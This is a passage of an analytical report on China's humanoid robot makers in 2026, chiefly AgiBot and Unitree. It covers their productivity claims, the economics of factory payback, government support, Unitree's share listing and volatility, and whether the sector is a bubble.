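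The one large total AgiBot has published isn't enough to work out how long the robots worked. Hu reports that 300 robots performing at Chimelong produced 33,480 Worken, or about 112 each, but doesn't say over what period. If they had been there for five weeks, each worked a little over three hours a day at an output ratio of 1, or more than six at a ratio of 0.5, and both are plausible for a theme park.

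AgiBot calculates Worken itself, and nobody outside the company checks it. The company has applied to register the name as a trademark, which a lawyer told Hu could stop competitors from using it. That would make it harder for Worken to become an industry standard. Lu Jiwen, a professor at Tsinghua University, had proposed a similar unit, "Woten", a few weeks earlier.

Billing by the Worken could eventually solve the verification problem, because a factory that paid this way would count its boxes carefully and have reason to dispute an inflated ratio. Wang Chuang imagines customers buying packages of robot work priced in Workens, though he said the idea was only at an early stage.

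### Why hasn't factory work spread?

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at the World Robot Conference on 20 August 2026 that makers couldn't yet roll out humanoids widely, according to Jimu News' (极目新闻) *"90后"新首富王兴兴谈"人形机器人尚未大规模推广"* (2026). He said this was because the robots were less efficient than people and needed new training for each new task. He called this the biggest bottleneck for the industry worldwide. Unitree has tried its robots in car factories and on simple jobs in its own plant.

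The statement deserves some weight because Wang made it the day after his company's shares began trading, when he had good reason to sound optimistic. He added that, with enough data, a model can succeed nearly 100% of the time in a fixed setting, but its success rate falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change, according to China News Service's (中国新闻网) *宇树科技董事长王兴兴：正在推动物理AI机器人自进化* (2026). This fits AgiBot's results at Longcheer, where the robots do a fixed job extremely well.

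Wang defines the breakthrough as the point when a robot can complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings from a spoken or written instruction. In August he expected this to take two to three years at best and five to ten at worst. He has since forecast a breakthrough within one to three years.

Even Wang's breakthrough wouldn't make robots reliable enough for most production lines. At Longcheer's pace, a robot that fails one task in five would fail 62 times an hour. But if a robot could already do a new job most of the time, engineers might need only a few days of recordings to make it reliable, and factories with short production runs could start to use it.

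Peng, however, told Gao that AgiBot could build tens of thousands of robots a year and that the main constraint was whether customers would pay. The two views partly overlap, because customers would pay for more robots if the robots were faster and needed less retraining.

### Large models, small models and general AI

AgiBot is betting on larger AI models and more computing power. Peng says its new GO-3 is the largest AI model for robots the industry has released, and Caixin reports that the company's training cluster will approach 10,000 chips this year. About 70% of AgiBot's research staff work on AI and 30% on hardware.

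Unitree's open model, WLA-1.0, has 6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 12 gigabytes. UBTech says the onboard computers that run its own robot model now need 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model of WLA-1.0's size should fit in the memory of a robot's onboard computer. UBTech's largest model has 100 billion parameters and would need about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

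Making the model open probably also suits Unitree because most of its humanoids go to researchers and universities, who can change the model and may well buy more of the robots it runs on. But competitors can use it too.

Both bets could fail if general AI models, such as those behind chatbots, learn to control robots better than specialised models do. General models are trained on text, pictures and video that cover far more of the world than any robot has encountered. Their makers also have much larger budgets, and every improvement in the models' reasoning would also help them control robots.

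*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built mainly for robots, but it is far below what a factory needs. The simulation also left out problems that real robots can have, such as worn gears or a dirty camera.

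Peng accepts that general models are moving into robotics but sees four problems with using them directly. Models running in the cloud can take ten minutes to half an hour to work out a simple task. A mistake that would be harmless in a chat can stop a production line. The models also lack experience of gravity and friction, and they don't normally check what their output did in the physical world. Makers can avoid some of the delay by having a large model plan the task while a small, fast one controls the movements.

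Peng also argues that AgiBot will win whether or not general models master robotics. If they do, companies with good robots will benefit, and if they don't, companies with robot data will still train the best specialised models. The first prediction is too optimistic, because if every maker could rent the same excellent model, AgiBot's spending on its own would be worth much less, and customers would choose robots mainly on price and reliability. Peng partly concedes this when he says that a company selling only hardware is easy to replace.

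General AI models already help the makers with engineering. Wang says Unitree is developing a system in which AI reads the latest research, writes control code and tests it in simulation before trying it on a real robot. AI and people then score the results. Peng says AgiBot has a similar system that uses models like GPT-6 Astra. So general AI could speed up the development of specialised robot models for a while before it replaces them, if it ever does.

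### When does a factory robot pay for itself?

A robot pays for itself once its savings add up to its purchase price. Its yearly saving is the cost of the labor it replaces, minus the cost of running it and paying the workers who attend to it.

The example below assumes that a robot costs 500,000 yuan with installation, slightly more than the average of 472,000 in Galbot's Yibin bid. The robot works two shifts a day at 80% of a person's output. A worker or an attendant costs 100,000 yuan a year, one attendant looks after ten robots, and repairs, electricity and software cost 50,000 yuan a year. These are round assumptions, not figures from a real factory.

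- Work replaced: 2 shifts × 100,000 × 0.8 = 160,000 yuan
- Attendants: 2 shifts × 100,000 ÷ 10 = 20,000 yuan
- Running costs: 50,000 yuan
- Yearly saving: 160,000 − 20,000 − 50,000 = 90,000 yuan
- Payback: 500,000 ÷ 90,000 = 5.6 years

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Yearly saving (yuan) | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 5.6 years |
| Robot and installation cost 300,000 yuan | 90,000 | 3.3 years |
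| Three shifts a day | 160,000 | 3.1 years |
| One shift a day | 20,000 | 25 years |
| Same output as a person | 130,000 | 3.8 years |
| Half a person's output | 30,000 | 16.7 years |
| One attendant per three robots | 43,000 | 11.5 years |
| One attendant per robot | −90,000 | never |
| Retraining for a new product costs 40,000 yuan a year | 50,000 | 10 years |
| Workers and attendants cost 300,000 yuan a year | 370,000 | 1.4 years |

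Whether a robot saves money depends on how many shifts it works, how much it produces and how many attendants it needs. If it does save money, its price determines how long the factory takes to recover the purchase. With one attendant per robot, the factory would lose money even if the robot were free. Peng made the same point to Hu when he said robots would never be used on a large scale if each one needed a "nanny".

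Cutting the price to 300,000 yuan shortens the payback period to 6.9 years if there is still one attendant for every three robots. Keeping the full price but moving to one attendant for every ten robots shortens it to 5.6 years. If a robot wears out after five years, neither change alone is enough for it to pay for itself.

The retraining row shows the cost of Wang's bottleneck. A factory that makes the same part for years pays for training once, but an electronics factory may change products every year. If a humanoid needs expensive retraining each time, it loses its main advantage over a cheaper robot arm.

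Wages make the largest difference in the table, which helps explain why AgiBot is looking for customers in Europe. The payback there would be longer than 1.4 years, because installation, safety approval and repairs would also cost more. But a robot too slow to replace a worker in Nanchang could still be worth buying in Munich.

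## How have governments, regulators and investors affected the growth?

Chinese governments have raised robot makers' sales mainly by buying robots and financing the centres and joint ventures that buy them. Investors have supplied even more money. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan when it listed in August 2026, nearly three times its revenue over the previous four quarters. Officials have warned twice about a rush into the industry, and the securities regulator has reportedly begun to hold back listings.

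### From national plans to orders

The Communist Party named humanoid robots one of six new drivers of economic growth in its guidelines for the five-year plan to 2030, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), a Bloomberg report. An economist quoted in the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) says the plan's outline lists embodied AI among the industries of the future. Such lists show state-owned companies, state funds and local officials which industries to support, although being listed doesn't itself bring a company any orders.

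| Form of support | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | State-owned companies' humanoid tenders, early 2025 to June 2026, in NetEase's count | 1.367 billion yuan |
| Planned purchases | State Grid's plan for 2026, covering all types of robot | 6.8 billion yuan |
| Joint ventures with makers | Local governments' share of the initial investment | as much as 80–90% |
| Shares | The National AI Fund's investment in AgiBot | not disclosed |
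| Grants | Unitree's one-off gains minus losses, January–September 2026 | 38 million yuan, not all of it grants |

The joint-venture figure is an estimate of what local governments could provide, not an official budget. It comes from an anonymous source close to humanoid investors, whom Reuters interviewed for *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (The Straits Times, 2026).

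Direct grants seem to matter much less than orders, at least at Unitree. Chinese listed companies normally count one-off government grants among the gains they exclude from recurring profit. At Unitree, those gains, net of losses, were only about 2% of revenue. This figure is a rough guide because it includes other items and excludes any support that recurs every year.

State investors also own stakes in the makers. The National AI Fund joined AgiBot's latest funding round, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Completes New Funding Round Worth Billions of Yuan* (2026). A Beijing district controls both a Leju shareholder and one of Leju's largest customers. A local government in that position has reasons to order robots besides their usefulness.

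Unitree is also getting closer to the state. It plans an industrial robot joint venture with a Beijing technology company and two subsidiaries of the state oil group China National Petroleum, according to *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* (胡, 2026). Robots could be valuable at an oil company's dangerous sites. But if the venture buys its robots from Unitree, investors will have to ask the same questions about those sales as about AgiBot's sales in Zhuhai.

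### Two official warnings

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, first warned of a bubble in November 2025. Its spokeswoman Li Chao said more than 150 companies were making very similar robots and that the country had to stop them from flooding the market and crowding out real research. Fortune called this a rare official expression of concern. Li also promised rules on how companies enter and leave the industry. UBTech's shares rose by more than 4% the next day, perhaps because investors expected a large maker to benefit if small ones closed.

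Li gave a second warning on 28 August 2026, nine days after Unitree's listing. Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026) reports her saying that places should develop the industry according to their own resources and strengths, and avoid blind imitation and a herd-like rush. Her first warning was mostly about companies. MLex's *China cautions local governments against indiscriminate robotics investment* (2026) interprets the second as aimed at local governments, which makes sense because companies don't choose projects to suit a region's resources.

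At the same press conference, Li announced more support. Yicai reports that the commission will plan a network of training grounds for embodied AI, build a system for collecting data from real robots and push companies to open their sites for testing. Reports of the event give no budget. These projects will need robots, so the commission is likely to add to publicly funded demand while warning local governments not to overdo it. The two policies are compatible if the commission wants fewer and better centres, but a maker that depends on orders from small cities could lose business.

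Draft national guidelines also call for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028. Li said common standards would make it cheaper to move an AI model from one robot to another. Customers could then change suppliers more easily, which would benefit the industry but put pressure on any maker that relies on locking customers into its own system.

There is little visible effect on the number of companies so far. The commission counted more than 150 in November 2025, and the Global Times counted more than 140 eleven months later, though the two counts may use different definitions.

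### Unitree's listing

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and its listing committee approved it on 1 June, according to headlines linked from Caijing.com.cn's (财经网) *宇树科技高开629% 总市值达4449亿元* (2026). Trading began on 19 August, five months after the exchange accepted the application.

Unitree offered about 40.45 million shares, a tenth of the company, at 150.80 yuan each. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026) puts that price at 219 times annual earnings. The sale raised about 6.1 billion yuan before fees, compared with the 4.2 billion Unitree had originally planned.

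Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan, which was also their peak. Small investors in China enter a draw for the right to buy new shares, and at that price a winning lot of Unitree shares was worth 474,600 yuan more than it had cost, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *宇树科技高开629%，总市值达4449亿* (2026). By 15 October the shares had fallen 63%, to 404.03 yuan.

Unitree's shares then rose by more than 60% in seven trading days, according to *宇树科技盘中涨超7%，7个交易日涨超60%，市值超2600亿元* (卢, 2026). On 25 October, JPMorgan raised its target price for the end of 2027 from 300 to 995 yuan, but most of the rise had already happened. On 10 November, the shares briefly reached 809 yuan, double their low, according to Eastmoney's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (东方财富网, 2026).

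Zhang Yiyi reports in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (2026) that Unitree's shares rose 20% on 23 November, the most the exchange allows in a day, and closed at 708 yuan. That implies a close of about 590 yuan the trading day before, a quarter below their level on 10 November. Investors who bought at the issue price and held until 23 November had 4.7 times their money, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 36%.

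### Unitree's price-to-sales ratio

A price-to-sales ratio is a company's market value divided by a year's revenue. Investors often use it for companies with little or no profit. Unitree's revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 is its 2025 revenue, plus the first nine months of 2026, minus the same nine months of 2025:

1,699 + 1,817 − 1,167 = 2,349 million yuan

On 28 October, the day it published its third-quarter results, Unitree was worth 281.5 billion yuan, or about 120 times that revenue. For the earlier dates, the table uses revenue of 2,076 million yuan, the total for the four quarters to June. Some market values and the share price for 28 October are calculated from Unitree's roughly 404 million shares.

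| 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Market value (billion yuan) | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 | 61.0 | 29 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 | 444.9 | 214 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 163.4 | 79 |
| 28 October | about 696 | 281.5 | 120 |
| 10 November, late morning | 785.27 | 317.6 | 135 |
| 23 November, close | 708 | 286.4 | 122 |

Unitree's share price changed far more between August and November than its business can have, probably because few of its shares can be traded. In *宇树科技股价一度大涨15.74%，市值直逼“浙股一哥”，发生了什么* (王, 2026), Wang Yanping calculates that only 7.44% of Unitree's value was in tradable shares on 9 November, and warns that this inflates the price. A modest amount of buying can therefore add tens of billions of yuan to Unitree's market value, although the owners of the other shares couldn't all sell at that price.

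On 19 August 2027, another 229 million shares become tradable, 7.6 times as many as trade now. Their owners don't have to sell, but many invested when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, so they could sell far below today's price and still make a large profit.

### What the securities regulator reportedly told banks

Press reports in September said the China Securities Regulatory Commission had made it harder for humanoid makers to list. The news site The Information reported on 9 September that the regulator had given some banks and investment firms "window guidance", an informal, unpublished instruction. Applicants would have to prove that they could generate recurring revenue, and be on track to narrow their losses or achieve real innovation.

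Reuters said in *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree's volatile debut* (The Straits Times, 2026) that it couldn't verify that report. Twelve days later, its own anonymous sources confirmed a slowdown but differed on how strict it was. One said listings were effectively frozen, while another said there was no formal ban. The regulator didn't respond to Reuters on either occasion, so the guidance is known only from press reports and has not been officially confirmed.

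The account is believable because two news organisations reported it from people familiar with the matter, and the regulator had an obvious motive after Unitree's shares fell by more than half. Still, how strict a "recurring revenue" test is depends on how the regulator defines the term. A laboratory that buys a new robot every year would provide recurring revenue, but a data-collection centre that orders 50 robots once wouldn't, even though the sale is real.

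One of Reuters' sources said the regulator was looking particularly at revenue from projects backed by local governments. The source estimated that some companies' valuations could fall by 60–70% without the revenue from data-collection centres. If price-to-sales ratios stayed the same, a fall that large would mean the companies got 60–70% of their revenue from the centres, more than the 45% that Leju reported for its main humanoid range. But investors would probably also lower the ratio. If a company lost 45% of its revenue and investors cut its ratio by a third, its value would fall by 63%.

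### AgiBot's valuation

AgiBot's reported valuation has risen fourfold since 2025.

| Date | Valuation (billion yuan) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | Earlier disclosure |
| July 2026 | 34.6–43.3 | Reported target for the Hong Kong listing |
| October 2026 | about 50 | Reported private funding round |
| December 2026 | above 60 | Reported private funding round |

The first two figures come from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* (2026). The third comes from TechNode's *Robot maker AGIBOT nears new funding round at RMB 50 billion valuation* (2026), which reported that AgiBot wanted to raise 1 to 1.5 billion yuan. TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026) attributes the latest valuation to Caijing.

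The price-to-sales ratio depends on which revenue figure the investor chooses.

| AgiBot's revenue | Amount (billion yuan) | Ratio at 50 billion | Ratio at 60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1.05 | 48 | 57 |
| Four quarters to June 2026, if 2025 sales were spread evenly | 2.5 | 20 | 24 |
| The same, without Swancor, if Peng's total includes it | 1.7 | 29 | 35 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 4.0 | 13 | 15 |

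Only the second and third rows are comparable with Unitree's ratio of 120, and both are less than a third of it. Unitree deserves some premium because it has audited accounts and makes a profit. But AgiBot's ratio is close to the 29 at which Unitree first sold its shares, and the 60 billion yuan valuation is almost exactly Unitree's total value at its issue price. Unitree's current share price is therefore the unusual figure.

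A private valuation is no more reliable a guide to a company's worth. AgiBot's investors bought a small part of the company, and the 60 billion figure comes from applying the price they paid to all the shares. Private investors also often negotiate protections that ordinary shareholders don't get, such as a right to sell their shares back to the company, and may pay more as a result.

AgiBot's valuation rose by a fifth in about seven weeks. In that time, Peng announced the half-year revenue in a speech and Unitree's shares recovered by about 75% from their low. Either could have helped, but Unitree's recovery may have mattered more to the investors because they had probably already seen AgiBot's accounts.

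### Why revenue matters so much before a listing

If investors value AgiBot at 24 times its revenue, an extra 100 million yuan of sales would add 2.4 billion yuan to its value. Selling a tenth of its shares would then raise 240 million yuan more. AgiBot could therefore lose 100 million yuan on those sales and still end up with more cash, as long as investors didn't notice the loss. At Unitree's ratio of 120, the same sales would add 12 billion yuan to the company's value.

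Any company that plans to sell shares has an incentive to make its revenue look higher, which is a reason to be careful with its figures. This doesn't mean that AgiBot has inflated its own. A company can also make its revenue look higher legally, for example by offering discounts to bring forward next year's orders or by announcing a total without saying what it includes.

A company loses much of this freedom when it publishes a prospectus. Auditors apply the rules on payments to customers and sales to related parties, and the company has to disclose its largest customers. Directors and sponsors (the banks that investigate an applicant and vouch for it to the exchange) can be liable to investors for false statements. *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong's booming market* (Chan, 2026) names Citic, CICC and Morgan Stanley as AgiBot's sponsors, citing sources. Sponsors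 have reputations to protect, although they also earn fees if the listing goes ahead.

Unitree's prospectus recorded slightly fewer humanoid sales for 2025 than the deliveries the company had announced in January. Outsiders can check those sales against Unitree's accounts, which nobody can yet do for AgiBot.

A prospectus restricts a company's numbers more than its descriptions of itself. AgiBot will still be able to define its market as "general-purpose AI robots" and quote a consultancy that ranks it first. But Hong Kong normally requires the latest accounts in a prospectus to be no more than six months old, so the accounts for a spring 2027 listing would have to cover the half-year that Peng described.

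### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect to resell at a higher price, with little regard for what the business will earn. Nobody can measure these motives directly, but Unitree's price can be compared with what the company would have to achieve to justify it.

If investors eventually value Unitree at 30 times its profit, which is still generous for a manufacturer, it would need a yearly profit of about 9.5 billion yuan to be worth 286 billion. At the 24% margin JPMorgan expects in 2028, that would require revenue of about 40 billion yuan, 17 times what Unitree had in the four quarters to September. Unitree would take more than six years to reach that revenue at this year's growth rate of 56%. An investor who bought in November would have earned nothing by then, because the company would be worth only what it was when they bought.

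The market may also be too small by then. IDC projects that makers will ship just over 510,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030. At Unitree's 2025 average price, those would bring in about 85 billion yuan, so Unitree would need nearly half of all humanoid revenue to reach 40 billion yuan without counting its robot dogs. It would need an even larger share if prices fall, as they probably will.

Unitree doesn't look cheap even on JPMorgan's optimistic forecasts. In November it was already valued at 21 times the revenue and 89 times the adjusted profit that the bank expects for 2028. The target price more than tripled in one revision, which shows how little evidence there is to base it on.

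Unitree also looks expensive compared with established companies. On 9 November its market value briefly came within 5% of that of Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras. According to Wang Yanping's figures, Hikvision's revenue over the first nine months of the year was about 41 times Unitree's, and its profit 33 times. Unitree's market value nearly equals the combined 2025 revenue of China's larger robot companies, which was a little over 300 billion yuan.

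Private investors have been careless too, according to Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital. He told Reuters that some founders attracted dozens of possible investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their business. He thinks the excitement exceeds that of China's internet and clean-energy booms. He also said the valuations of some private projects had already fallen by 30–50%.

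Sales growth is the first argument against calling the boom a bubble. By the lowest estimate, makers shipped 3.7 times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Unitree is profitable even after nearly tripling its research spending. If robots learn new tasks easily within the next few years, today's revenue will be a poor guide to the size of the market. Investors missed some excellent internet companies for a similar reason, because they valued them by their sales at the time.

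There is some evidence of technical progress behind the share price. Unitree's shares rose by as much as 15.74% on 9 November after Apple researchers published HALO, a control system they had tested on Unitree's G1 humanoid. HALO succeeded in 91% of 360 single-task trials in six places it hadn't mapped in advance. But the software was Apple's, and Unitree supplied a good research robot, a product it already sells. People still had to write prompts and design key poses for each new task.

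Executives and investors told Reuters that Beijing now wants to see robots in use and products that sell, so the regulator's caution does not mean that the state is abandoning the industry. Ruiying Zhao of S&P Global Market Intelligence said investors' mood had changed from "blanket euphoria to selective rationality". Unitree's shares had their best weeks after she said this, so the euphoria may not be over.

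Unitree's share price seems to be a bubble, because the company would need years of near-perfect results to justify it. The term fits the industry's revenue less well, because customers did receive tens of thousands of robots, although much of that revenue depends on public money and some of it may not last. AgiBot's valuation, at 20 to 35 times revenue, is high but would be defensible if the company kept doubling its sales. A crash in Unitree's shares would hurt other makers, because loss-making companies need investors to keep funding their research.

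### AgiBot's listing plans in December 2026

Reuters said at least half a dozen humanoid companies were preparing to go public, including AgiBot, Deep Robotics and X Square Robot. In July, market sources expected AgiBot to list as early as August, but it still hadn't by early December.

Private money has made the delay easier to bear. TechNode counted ten AgiBot funding rounds before October, and Gasgoo counts twelve including the latest, so the company may have closed two this autumn. Its subsidiaries are raising money separately. The rental platform Qingtian announced a round worth hundreds of millions of yuan on 13 November, and the robot-hand maker Lingjie reached a valuation of more than $1 billion after a round in June. The state also financed a humanoid maker through the National AI Fund, at most a few months after its securities regulator reportedly began to slow similar companies'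 stock market listings.

The latest round may postpone the listing because of Hong Kong's 120-day rule. If the round closed around 1 December, trading couldn't start before the end of March 2027. But as Gasgoo describes the rule, it matters only if AgiBot has already applied, which it could have done confidentially. If it hasn't applied, the bigger uncertainty is registration with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which mainland companies also need for a Hong Kong share sale.
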